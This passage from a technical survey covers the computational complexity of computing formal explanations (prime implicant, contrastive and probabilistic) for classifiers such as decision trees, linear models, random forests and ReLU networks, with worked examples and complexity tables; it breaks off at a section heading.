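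Marques-Silva notes that the algorithm can also start from any smaller set of features known to force the prediction, which saves checks. A similar loop finds a contrastive explanation by starting with all features free to change and fixing each one in turn if the remaining free features can still change the prediction. In the conference example, examining the features in the same order leaves only the applications feature free, and changing its value alone leads to a rejection.

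### Trees and circuits

A set of features forces a decision tree's prediction exactly when it blocks every path to a leaf of another class. To block a path, the set must include a feature whose value in the instance fails one of the path's tests. Marques-Silva's example is a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, with five binary features that record whether x occupies the middle square and each of the four corners. In the instance, x occupies the two right-hand corners and none of the other three squares, and the tree predicts class 1. Three paths lead to class 0:

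| Path to class 0 | Features that block it |
|---|---|
| middle = 0, top left = 0, bottom right = 0 | bottom right |
| middle = 0, top left = 0, bottom right = 1, bottom left = 0, top right = 0 | top right |
| middle = 0, top left = 1, bottom left = 0, top right = 0 | top left, top right |

Fixing the two right-hand corners blocks all three paths, and neither corner is enough alone, so they form a prime implicant explanation. The instance's own path tests all five features, so using it as the explanation would add three redundant conditions. Marques-Silva notes that paths in other trees can contain arbitrarily many redundant conditions. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes one pass over the tree, so the deletion algorithm takes time proportional to at most $n$ times the tree's size.

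For a deterministic and decomposable circuit, one upward pass with a coalition's features fixed computes the coalition's value, which is the circuit's expected output given those features. Under the uniform distribution, the coalition forces acceptance exactly when this value is 1 and rejection exactly when it is 0.

The same shortcut works for every class of classifiers whose Shapley values take polynomial time under product distributions. By the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues, we can then compute expected outputs in polynomial time too. The reverse is false, because for some models the check is easy while exact Shapley values are #P-hard:

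| Model, with its predicted class as the output | Checking whether a set forces the prediction | Exact Shapley values, independent features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuits | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Monotonic classifiers | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Linear threshold classifiers | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Voting ensembles of trees | coNP-complete | #P-hard |
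| Neural networks with ReLU activations | coNP-complete | #P-hard |

In the two middle rows, counting the accepted inputs is hard, but we can find the input most likely to change the prediction and test only that one.

### Monotonic classifiers

In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) studies how to explain these models, and Marques-Silva describes an algorithm for doing so. To check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, we fix those features and evaluate the classifier twice, once with all the other features at their lowest values and once with them all at their highest. If both evaluations give the same class, every input in between gets that class too.

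One of Marques-Silva's examples is a classifier that grades students from four marks between 0 and 10. The final score is the larger of the project mark and the weighted sum

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework.

A score of at least 9 earns an A, and the thresholds for B, C, D and E are 7, 5, 4 and 2. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project scores 9.5, which is an A. The deletion algorithm finds an explanation with eight evaluations:

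| Mark examined | Grade with free marks at 0 | Grade with free marks at 10 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | Keep |
| Exam | E | A | Keep |
| Homework | A | A | Remove |
| Project | A | A | Remove |

The quiz and the exam are enough for an A, whatever the student gets for the homework and the project.

The formula ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) from the counting proofs is also monotonic. Computing exact Shapley values for formulas of this type is #P-hard, but finding a prime implicant explanation takes at most two evaluations per feature.

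### Linear classifiers and naive Bayes

A linear classifier accepts an input when its score, a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, is positive. Each feature affects the score separately, so the worst case for a set is easy to find: give each free feature the value that lowers the score most. Let $\Gamma$ be the score of an accepted instance, and let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which feature $i$ can lower it. A set $S$ forces acceptance exactly when

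$$\sum_{i \notin S} \delta_i < \Gamma.$$

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) turn this condition into a greedy method in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. They sort the features by $\delta_i$ and fix them from the largest down, until the $\delta_i$ of the remaining features sum to less than $\Gamma$. After sorting, this takes a single pass. For any number of fixed features, fixing those with the largest $\delta_i$ leaves the smallest remaining sum, so the result is also a minimum explanation. Choosing which features to fix resembles the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general, but sorting solves it here because each feature adds one to the explanation's size.

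Naive Bayes classifiers are linear after taking logarithms, because their log-odds are a sum with one term per feature. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier predicts whether a listener is young or older from their opinions of four radio stations. 10% of listeners are young, which contributes ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 to the log-odds of being young. The instance is a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4.

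| Opinion | Probability if young | Probability if older | Contribution to the log-odds | $\delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | 6.42 |
| Dislikes station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | 5.89 |
| Likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −2.83 | 0 |
| Dislikes station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 2.48 |

The log-odds are 2.53, so the classifier predicts "young". (Marques-Silva and colleagues round their intermediate values and get 2.56.) Station 3 has a $\delta_i$ of 0 because the listener's opinion of it already counts against the prediction. If only station 1 is fixed, changes to the other opinions could lower the log-odds by up to 5.89 + 2.48 = 8.37, which is more than 2.53. Fixing station 2 as well reduces the possible drop to 2.48, which is less than 2.53, so the opinions of stations 1 and 2 form the explanation.

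The greedy method also avoids the costly conversion into a decision diagram that Shih and colleagues' method needs.

### Additive models and nearest neighbours

The greedy method works for any additive model, whose score is a sum of one function per feature, as long as we can find the lowest value of each function. The functions don't have to be linear. For example, Marques-Silva and colleagues allow a categorical feature to have a separate score for each category.

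If the score also includes terms for pairs of features, the check becomes coNP-complete, because we can no longer choose the worst value of each feature separately. To show hardness, we take a graph and use one binary feature per vertex to split the vertices into two groups. The score starts at $k - \tfrac12$, with $k$ at least 1, and drops by 1 for every edge between the groups. The model therefore accepts the input that puts all vertices in the same group. The empty set forces this acceptance exactly when no split has $k$ or more edges between the groups. Deciding whether some split has at least $k$ such edges is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-complete.

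A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the class of the closest row in its training data. Suppose all features are binary and the distance is the number of features on which two inputs differ. To check whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, we take each training row of another class in turn, copy its values into the free features and classify the result. If none of these inputs changes the prediction, no other values of the free features will. This is because copying a value from a row where it differs from the input reduces the distance to that row by one and to any other row by at most one, so if that row was the closest, it stays the closest.

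For example, suppose the training data consist of an approved applicant 1, 1, 0 and a declined applicant 0, 0, 1. The instance 1, 1, 1 is closer to the approved one. Fixing only its first feature and copying the rest from the declined applicant gives 1, 0, 1, which the classifier declines. Fixing the first two and copying the third gives 1, 1, 1 again, which is approved, so these two features force the approval. The argument doesn't extend to classifiers in which several neighbours vote. To change class, an input must then be close to several rows of the other class, and those rows may have different values for the free features.

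### Formulas and decision lists

For an OR of ANDs, the difficulty depends on the prediction. A set forces a rejection exactly when it contradicts every AND, which we can check in one pass. Checking whether a set forces an acceptance is coNP-complete, since the empty set does so exactly when the formula is always true. For an AND of ORs, checking for acceptance is the easy case and checking for rejection is coNP-complete. Ignatiev and colleagues mention that in this easy case, we can find a prime implicant contained in a given satisfying assignment in polynomial time. For decision trees, both checks are easy because the paths provide an OR of ANDs for each class.

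Decision lists lack this advantage. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class. We can write any OR of ANDs as a decision list by turning each AND into a rule that predicts 1 and adding a default of 0 at the end. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one explanation for every decision list unless P = NP. Being able to read a list from top to bottom therefore doesn't make it easy to find which of an instance's values are enough for the prediction.

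### Random forests

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that deciding whether a set of features is a prime implicant explanation of a random forest's prediction is D^P-complete when the forest classifies by majority vote. Problems in D^P combine an NP question with a coNP question. Here the coNP question is whether the set forces the prediction, and the NP question is whether it stops doing so whichever feature is removed. The hardness proof is a reduction from deciding whether a given set is a prime implicant of an OR of ANDs, which is already known to be D^P-complete. The reduction builds a forest like the one in the #P-hardness proof for majority voting, but with one tree for each of the formula's $n$ ANDs and $n-1$ extra trees that always vote 1. A single true AND is then enough for a majority, so the forest and the formula have the same prime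 implicants.

This theorem is about verifying a proposed explanation. Finding one is NP-hard by the argument used for arbitrary formulas, where an empty explanation shows that the formula is always true. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) shows that the first half of verification, checking whether a set forces a forest's prediction, is coNP-complete on its own.

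They also propose an easier substitute, the majoritary reason. This is a set of features that must force the individual votes of more than half of the trees, rather than only the majority vote, and removing any feature must break this property. Each tree can be checked in linear time, so the deletion algorithm takes time at most proportional to $n$ times the size of the forest.

A majoritary reason always forces the forest's prediction, but it can contain redundant features. For example, if three trees vote $x_1$, NOT $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first two votes always cancel out, so $x_2$ alone forces the prediction for the instance 1, 1. But $x_2$ forces only one tree's vote, so the only majoritary reason is {$x_1$, $x_2$}. Audemard and colleagues prove that the number of redundant features can be arbitrarily large in forests with three or more trees. A majoritary reason can still be a useful starting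 point for the deletion algorithm, which then skips the hard check for every feature the reason leaves out.

### Neural networks with ReLU activations

A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. On binary inputs, a single unit can compute an AND. For example,

$$\max(0,\; x_2 + x_3 - 1)$$

is 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. For a negated feature, we use $1 - x$ in place of $x$. A network with one hidden layer can therefore represent any OR of ANDs, with one unit per AND and an output that accepts when the sum of the units is positive. For $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$), two units are enough. It follows that checking whether a set forces a prediction is coNP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

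### How the size of an ensemble matters

The hardness proof uses forests with many trees. People often simplify ensembles by using fewer or smaller models, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these changes make explanations easier to compute.

The check stays coNP-complete even when the size of every tree, linear model or network in the ensemble is bounded by a constant. For trees, this follows from the reduction above, because deciding whether an OR of ANDs is always true is coNP-complete even when each AND has only three conditions, and a tree with three tests can represent such an AND.

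Having fewer models makes the check easier for trees but not for linear models. Bassan and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete for an ensemble of just two linear classifiers, by a reduction from the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether any of some given positive integers add up to exactly a target $c$. Two classifiers are enough because one can accept a selection of the numbers when its total is at least $c$, and the other when its total is at most $c$. If the ensemble accepts only when both do, it accepts exactly the selections that total $c$. The empty set of features therefore forces a rejection exactly when no such selection exists. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and a target of 3, the ensemble accepts {3} and {1, 2}, so the empty set doesn't force a rejection.

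As with Shapley values for linear threshold classifiers, this proof relies on weights with many digits. For two classifiers with small integer weights, the same feature-by-feature method takes polynomial time if it tracks both running totals together, but the number of possible combinations of totals grows exponentially with the number of classifiers.

For $k$ trees with at most $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ ways to choose one leaf per tree. For each choice, we test whether some input that agrees with the instance on the set reaches all $k$ leaves, and whether their votes change the prediction. When $k$ is fixed, this takes polynomial time, and so does finding one explanation. Bassan and colleagues credit this result to Ordyniak and colleagues.

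The exponent is probably unavoidable, because Bassan and colleagues show that the check is coW[1]-complete when $k$ is the parameter. Under a standard assumption, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is a fixed-degree polynomial in the input size multiplied by some function of $k$. If $m$ is bounded by a constant, however, $m^k$ is bounded by a function of $k$ alone, so such algorithms exist no matter how large the trees are.

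Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. With 64 leaves per tree, three trees have about 262,000 combinations of leaves and five have about 1.1 billion, so checking them all is practical only for very small ensembles. These are worst-case figures, and SAT solvers rarely need to examine every combination. Izza and Marques-Silva report that their solver-based method explains forests of realistic size, usually in a fraction of a second.

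## Finding the smallest explanation, or all of them

The deletion algorithm can return a long explanation when a much shorter one exists, depending on the order in which it examines the features. Finding a minimum explanation, or listing every explanation so that someone can choose among them, takes more than one check per feature.

### One more quantifier

An explanation with at most $k$ features exists if

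$$\exists S,\ |S| \le k,\ \ \forall z:\quad z_S = x_S \ \Rightarrow\ f(z) = f(x).$$

The deletion algorithm only has to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction for all values of the other features. To find a minimum explanation, we also have to search among the sets of size $k$. Deciding whether one of these sets is an explanation is in NP if checking a set takes polynomial time, but it can be at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the check is coNP-complete.

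Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) work out the complexity for three kinds of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Audemard and colleagues prove that finding minimum explanations is as hard for voting forests as for neural networks. The last column of the table is for the smallest contrastive explanation, the fewest features we must change to change the prediction.

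| Model | Minimum explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear threshold classifiers | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision trees and free binary decision diagrams | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Voting forests | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural networks with ReLU activations | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete |

For linear classifiers, the greedy method already gives a minimum explanation. For decision diagrams, one upward pass finds the smallest contrastive explanation. At each node, it compares how many features must change along each branch, adding 1 for the branch that the instance doesn't take.

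Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if questions like these are easier to answer for models in that class. By that standard, trees and linear classifiers are both more interpretable than neural networks. Neither is more interpretable than the other, because minimum explanations are easier to find for linear classifiers, while accepted inputs are easier to count for trees. They don't claim that this standard captures what people mean by interpretability.

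Their proof for neural networks starts from a problem that Christopher Umans showed to be $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Given a formula that is an OR of ANDs, and one of those ANDs, $t$, the problem is to decide whether at most $k$ of the conditions in $t$ are enough to make the formula true. A network can compute the formula, but an instance gives a value to every variable, so a short explanation might use variables outside $t$. Barceló and colleagues therefore make $k+1$ copies of each outside variable and join $k+1$ copies of the formula with AND, each using its own copies of those variables. Any set of $k$ features leaves at least one copy of the formula with all its outside variables free, so fixing outside variables no longer helps.

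Audemard and colleagues' majoritary reasons must force the individual votes of more than half the trees. They are easier to minimise because checking a candidate takes linear time, although finding a smallest one is still NP-complete.

### Why decision trees are already hard

Barceló and colleagues prove hardness for trees by a reduction from the dominating set problem. A set of vertices in a directed graph is dominating if every vertex outside the set has an arrow coming from a vertex inside it. Deciding whether a graph has a dominating set of at most $k$ vertices is NP-complete even if the arrows form no cycles.

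The tree has one feature per vertex, and every feature of the instance is 1. The tree tests the vertices one by one, each before the vertices that have arrows to it. If every test gives 1, the tree accepts. If $v$ is the first vertex to give 0, the tree tests the vertices with arrows to $v$, accepts if at least one of them is 1, and rejects otherwise.

With arrows from $a$ to $b$ and $c$, and from $b$ and $c$ to $d$, there are four paths to rejection:

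| First vertex with value 0 | Path to rejection | Features that block it |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | $d=0$, $b=0$, $c=0$ | $b$, $c$, $d$ |
| $c$ | $d=1$, $c=0$, $a=0$ | $a$, $c$ |
| $b$ | $d=1$, $c=1$, $b=0$, $a=0$ | $a$, $b$ |
| $a$ | $d=1$, $c=1$, $b=1$, $a=0$ | $a$ |

The features that block a path are the vertex itself and those with arrows to it. A set of features therefore blocks every path exactly when it is a dominating set. Here a minimum explanation consists of $a$ and any one of the other three features.

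### Approximating the minimum

Because the reduction preserves sizes exactly, limits on approximating the smallest dominating set also apply to the smallest explanation of a tree. One such limit comes from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest given sets that together contain every element. We can write a set cover problem as a graph with arrows from a top vertex to each set, and from each set to its elements. The smallest dominating set has one more vertex than the smallest cover has sets.

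Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set cover within a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)\ln N$ of the smallest, where $N$ is the number of elements and $\varepsilon$ is any positive constant. It follows that, under the same assumption, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within a factor of $c \log n$ of the minimum size for trees with $n$ features.

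A greedy method comes close to this limit. It repeatedly adds the feature that blocks the most remaining paths. By the standard analysis of set cover, the explanation it finds is at most $1 + \ln m$ times as large as the smallest one, where $m$ is the number of leaves of the other class. With 1,000 such leaves, the factor is about 7.9, though in practice the explanation is often much smaller than this bound.

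For voting forests and neural networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a factor unless P = NP. An algorithm that guarantees any factor must return the empty set whenever that set forces the prediction, and deciding whether it does is coNP-complete. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that when explanations may fail on some inputs, the smallest one is hard to approximate even for a single tree.

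### Which parameters help

NP-hard problems can become manageable when some part of the input is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter $k$ if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(k) \cdot n^c,$$

where $n$ is the input size, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can be any computable function. The exponent of $n$ must not depend on $k$. With $n = 100$ and $k = 10$, an algorithm that takes $2^k n$ steps needs about 100,000, while one that takes $n^k$ steps needs $10^{20}$.

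Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, apply this theory to trees, rule-based models and their ensembles. They count 2,304 combinations of problem, variant and parameter. For minimum explanations, the main cases are:

| Model | Parameter | Finding a minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Size of the explanation | W[2]-hard, so probably not fixed-parameter tractable |
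| Decision tree | Number of leaves of one class | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Voting ensemble of trees | Size of the explanation | coNP-hard even for size 0 |
| Voting ensemble of trees | Number of trees | NP-hard even for one tree |
| Voting ensemble of trees | Number of trees and leaves of one class per tree, together | Fixed-parameter tractable |

Set cover, parameterized by the size of the cover, is among the hardest problems in the class W[2], which are believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable. By the reduction above, finding a smallest explanation for a tree is at least as hard when the parameter is the size of the explanation. Knowing that a short explanation exists therefore doesn't make it much easier to find in the worst case.

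The smallest explanation is easier to find when one class has few leaves. If the class other than the instance's has $m$ leaves, we can go through the features one at a time and record, for each set of paths to those leaves, the fewest features that block it. There are only $2^m$ such sets, or 1,024 for ten leaves. If the instance's own class has few leaves, we can try every subset of them as the leaves that stay reachable, since each subset determines which features to fix.

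Ordyniak and colleagues have a more general method that also covers ensembles. They turn the model into a circuit, with a majority gate for the vote, and express the explanation problem in a logic that can refer to sets of gates. Known algorithms then solve the problem quickly if the circuit's graph is close to a tree, for example if it has small treewidth. A decision tree with $m$ leaves of one class becomes an OR of $m$ ANDs, or the negation of such an OR. Removing these gates leaves almost no connections in the graph, so the treewidth is at most slightly more than $m$. For an ensemble, the bound grows with the total number of such leaves across its trees.

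Finding a smallest contrastive explanation can also be hard for readable models, even when the explanation is small. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[2]-hard for decision lists when parameterized by explanation size, although it takes polynomial time for decision trees.

The number of layers also seems to matter for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues study networks whose weights have few digits, again with the size of the contrastive explanation as the parameter. Finding the smallest contrastive explanation is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, assuming that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes based on majority gates doesn't collapse.

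### Listing every explanation

A single prediction can have exponentially many prime implicant explanations. Consider a majority vote over 21 features, all of which are 1. Any 11 of them force the outcome and no 10 do, so there are

$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$$

explanations. This is the most that any classifier with 21 features can have for one instance, because no explanation contains another, and Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that no larger family of subsets has this property.

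Printing a list this long takes exponential time in the number of features, so theorists use other standards for enumeration algorithms. An algorithm is output-polynomial if its total time is polynomial in the size of the input plus the number of solutions. It runs in incremental polynomial time if it finds the first $k$ solutions in time polynomial in $k$ and the input size. Polynomial delay, the strictest of the three, requires the time to find each new solution to be polynomial in the input size alone.

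Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues showed that linear classifiers meet the strictest standard, polynomial delay. One way to achieve it is to sort the features by how far each can lower the score, largest first, then decide in turn whether to fix each one or leave it free. A branch ends with an explanation as soon as the fixed features force the prediction. No fixed feature is redundant, because the prediction wasn't guaranteed without the last one, and each earlier one can lower the score at least as much. The search skips any branch where fixing all the remaining features wouldn't force the prediction, so every branch it follows leads to a new explanation. For the radio listener from the naive Bayes example, leaving either of the first two stations free makes the prediction impossible to guarantee, so the explanation found earlier is the only one.

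*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* gives an algorithm that lists, in incremental polynomial time, all the prime implicants of a function represented by a decision-DNNF circuit. In these circuits, AND gates are decomposable and every OR gate tests a feature, as the nodes of a decision diagram do. The class includes decision trees and free binary decision diagrams.

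A simpler, output-polynomial version works up from the leaves. At an AND gate, it combines every prime implicant of one input with every one of the other. At a node that tests $x$, it collects the prime implicants that hold on both branches, and adds the condition on $x$ to those that hold on only one. A function never has fewer prime implicants than either of its branches, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one.

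This argument fails if we want only the prime implicants that match a given instance. Suppose a classifier first tests $x$. If $x = 0$, it takes a majority vote over 21 other features, and if $x = 1$, it accepts only when all 21 are 1. When all 22 features are 1, the only explanation is the set of 21. But the branch for $x = 0$ has 352,716 prime implicants that match the instance, and the algorithm would have to list them all to find that one explanation.

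Nobody knows whether a better method could avoid this. The same paper proves that finding an output-polynomial algorithm for listing all the explanations of one instance, even for decision trees, would resolve a long-standing open question about listing the minimal hitting sets of a family of sets.

### Explanations as hitting sets

A hitting set contains at least one element from every set in a family. Prime implicant explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the prime implicant explanations. If we fix a set of features that misses some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, and changing them can change the prediction. Conversely, if fixing the set doesn't guarantee the prediction, some change to the other features changes it, so those features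 contain a contrastive explanation that the set misses.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, use a classifier with four features that accepts when

($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR ($x_1$ AND $x_4$) OR ($x_3$ AND $x_4$).

The model rejects the instance 0, 1, 0, 0. The prime implicant explanations are the feature sets {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The model accepts if we change feature 1 alone or features 3 and 4 together, so the contrastive explanations are {1} and {3, 4}. A set that hits both must contain feature 1 and either 3 or 4.

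An enumeration algorithm can use this duality to build both lists together. At each step, it picks a candidate set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and contains no prime implicant explanation found so far. If the candidate forces the prediction, the algorithm shrinks it to a new prime implicant explanation. Otherwise, the features outside it contain a new contrastive explanation. If the algorithm always picks a smallest candidate, the example takes four steps:

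| Candidate | Forces the rejection? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No | Contrastive, {3, 4} |
| {3} | No | Contrastive, {1} |
| {1, 3} | Yes | Prime implicant, {1, 3} |
| {1, 4} | Yes | Prime implicant, {1, 4} |

No candidates remain, so both lists are complete. If the algorithm tries the smallest candidates first, the first one that forces the prediction is a minimum explanation, because every explanation must contain a feature from each contrastive explanation found so far. The number of steps is the total number of explanations of both kinds, so someone who wants only one kind may have to wait while the algorithm finds many of the other. Choosing a smallest candidate is itself NP-hard.

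For a decision tree, the contrastive explanations are easy to list: they are the sets of features that block a path to another class, leaving out any set that contains another. The prime implicant explanations are the minimal hitting sets of these sets. The fastest known algorithm for listing minimal hitting sets, by Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan, takes time that grows slightly faster than a polynomial in the combined size of the input and output.

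### Features in some or all explanations

Often we only want to know whether a particular feature, such as an applicant's gender, can appear in an explanation. Huang and colleagues call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one prime implicant explanation, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. In their example, feature 1 is necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

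We can check whether a feature appears in every explanation by fixing all the other features and evaluating the model on the feature's other possible values. If the prediction ever changes, every explanation has to include the feature. If it never changes, the other features are enough to force the prediction, and removing redundant features from that set gives an explanation without the feature. For a binary feature, the check takes one extra evaluation, even for a neural network.

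Relevance is harder to decide, because a feature may matter only in combination with certain other features. A feature is relevant exactly when some set of features containing it forces the prediction but no longer does so once the feature is removed.

| Model | Deciding whether a feature is relevant |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | Polynomial |
| Linear threshold classifiers | NP-complete |
| Monotonic classifiers | NP-complete |
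| Free binary decision diagrams, deterministic and decomposable circuits | NP-complete |
| ORs of ANDs, voting forests, neural networks | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

By the duality, a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. For a tree, we can therefore check whether the feature occurs in a blocking set that contains no other blocking set. The tic-tac-toe tree has two such sets, {bottom right} and {top right}. The top left corner occurs only in a blocking set that contains one of these two, so it is irrelevant even though the instance's path tests it.

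For linear classifiers, an irrelevant feature is a dummy player in a weighted majority game. Since recognising a dummy is coNP-complete, recognising a relevant feature is NP-complete. Finding a minimum explanation is thus easier for linear classifiers than for trees, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder.

Huang and colleagues prove hardness for monotonic classifiers by reducing from SAT. They start with a CNF formula in which no literal appears in every clause and replace each variable with two features, one for "true" and one for "false", so the formula needs no negations. The classifier accepts if both features of some variable are 1, or if an extra feature is 1 and the rewritten formula is satisfied. When every feature is 1, each variable's pair of features is an explanation on its own. An explanation with the extra feature can't contain such a pair, so it selects at most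 one truth value for each variable, and the selected values must satisfy the formula. The extra feature is therefore relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

So far, an explanation has had to hold for every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur. If we know which inputs are possible, we can require it to hold only for those, which often makes explanations shorter. Suppose every conference paper with nice applications also proposes a new framework. Then the explanation for acceptance no longer needs to include the framework, because following the guidelines and having nice applications are enough.

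The deletion algorithm still works with this definition, because fixing more features can't break a guarantee. For an arbitrary classifier, the check stays in coNP as long as we can quickly test whether an input is possible. But constraints can make the check hard even for a simple classifier. Suppose the classifier returns a feature $y$, and an input is possible if $y = 1$ or if its other features satisfy some CNF formula. For an instance with $y = 1$, the empty set forces the prediction exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the check is coNP-complete. If each constraint involves at most two binary features, as in the conference example, the check remains polynomial for trees, because we can test, for each path, whether a possible input follows it.

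Constraints can also create explanations that are valid but uninformative. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* gives an example, shown here with 22 features, in which the classifier returns the value of feature 22, and the constraint is that this feature is 1 exactly when at least 11 of the other 21 are. When all the features are 1, feature 22 alone is an explanation. So is every set of 11 other features, which adds 352,716 explanations that leave out the only feature the classifier uses.

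The paper's remedy is to compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that match them. A coverage-based explanation must guarantee the prediction, and no other explanation that guarantees it for the same instance may cover all the same inputs and more. In the example, only feature 22 qualifies, because it covers every input that any of the sets of 11 covers, and more.

This definition makes explanations harder to compute in general. To show that an explanation fails the test, we have to find another set of features that guarantees the prediction and has larger coverage. Confirming either property means checking all possible inputs, so the test combines "there exists" with "for all", as the search for a minimum explanation does. Without constraints, larger coverage means fewer conditions, so the definition gives ordinary prime implicant explanations and the computation is no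 harder than for those.

Another option is to require an explanation to hold only for the rows of a dataset. Checking a set of features then takes one pass over the data for any model, so the deletion algorithm runs in polynomial time even for neural networks. Finding a minimum explanation is still NP-hard, because for each row with a different prediction, the explanation must include at least one feature on which that row differs from the instance.

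The guarantee no longer extends to new inputs, and explanations of different predictions can conflict. Suppose the data contain one approved applicant with feature values (1, 1) and one rejected applicant with (0, 0). "The first feature is 1" explains the approval and "the second feature is 0" explains the rejection, but a new applicant with values (1, 0) matches both.

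## Explanations that hold with high probability

A prime implicant explanation has to rule out every counterexample, including combinations of values that almost never occur, and this can make it very long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a linear classifier with 1,000 binary features. The first feature has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the classifier accepts an input when the weighted sum is at least 1,250. If every feature of the instance is 1, an explanation needs the first feature and any 250 of the others. But if we fix only the first feature and toss a fair coin for each of the rest, about 500 of them will be 1, and the chance that the classifier rejects the input is far below one in a million.

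We can therefore shorten explanations by asking for a set $S$ that preserves the prediction with probability at least $\delta$ when we draw the other features at random:

$$\Pr_z\,[\,f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\,] \ge \delta.$$

Researchers call such a set a δ-relevant set, a δ-sufficient reason or a weak probabilistic abductive explanation. When $\delta = 1$ and every input has positive probability, the condition is ordinary sufficiency. For an accepted instance, the probability is the value of the coalition $S$ under conditional SHAP. In the conference example, fixing guidelines gives a probability of 5/8, and fixing both guidelines and framework gives 3/4. Two features are enough for $\delta = 3/4$, but certainty requires three.

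Most of the theory assumes the free features are drawn uniformly. Subercaseaux and his co-authors motivate their work with a bank customer who wants a reason for a rejection that also applies to 95% of applicants with the same profile. Under the uniform distribution, the guarantee covers 95% of the possible combinations of the free features' values, which may describe a very different share of actual applicants.

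### Adding a feature can lower the probability

Fixing the absent theoretical result as well as the guidelines lowers the probability of acceptance from 5/8 to 1/4. Counting the papers that match each set shows why:

| Features fixed | Matching papers | Accepted | Rejected | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 5 | 11 | 5/16 |
| guidelines | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5/8 |
| guidelines, theory | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
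| guidelines, framework | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| guidelines, framework, applications | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Fixing another feature never adds a counterexample, but it can remove many accepted papers and few rejected ones. When $\delta = 1$, only the number of rejected papers matters, which is why the deletion algorithm works for exact explanations.

For smaller $\delta$, the algorithm can return a set that is larger than necessary. Suppose $\delta = 5/8$ and it examines framework, applications, theory and guidelines, in that order. It keeps framework, because the other three features give a probability of only 1/2, and it keeps applications for the same reason. It then removes theory and keeps guidelines. The result has three features, although guidelines alone would be enough. Framework and applications are no longer needed once theory is removed, but the algorithm does not go back to check them.

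A second pass would fix the problem here, but not in every case. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give the example of a tree over three features that accepts every input except those with exactly two 1s. For the instance 1, 1, 1 and $\delta = 5/8$, removing any one feature lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps all three. The empty set also qualifies, because the tree accepts five of the eight inputs.

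A qualifying set is locally minimal if removing any single feature lowers the probability below $\delta$, and subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets qualifies. For exact explanations, the two properties are equivalent.

### Guessing a set, then counting

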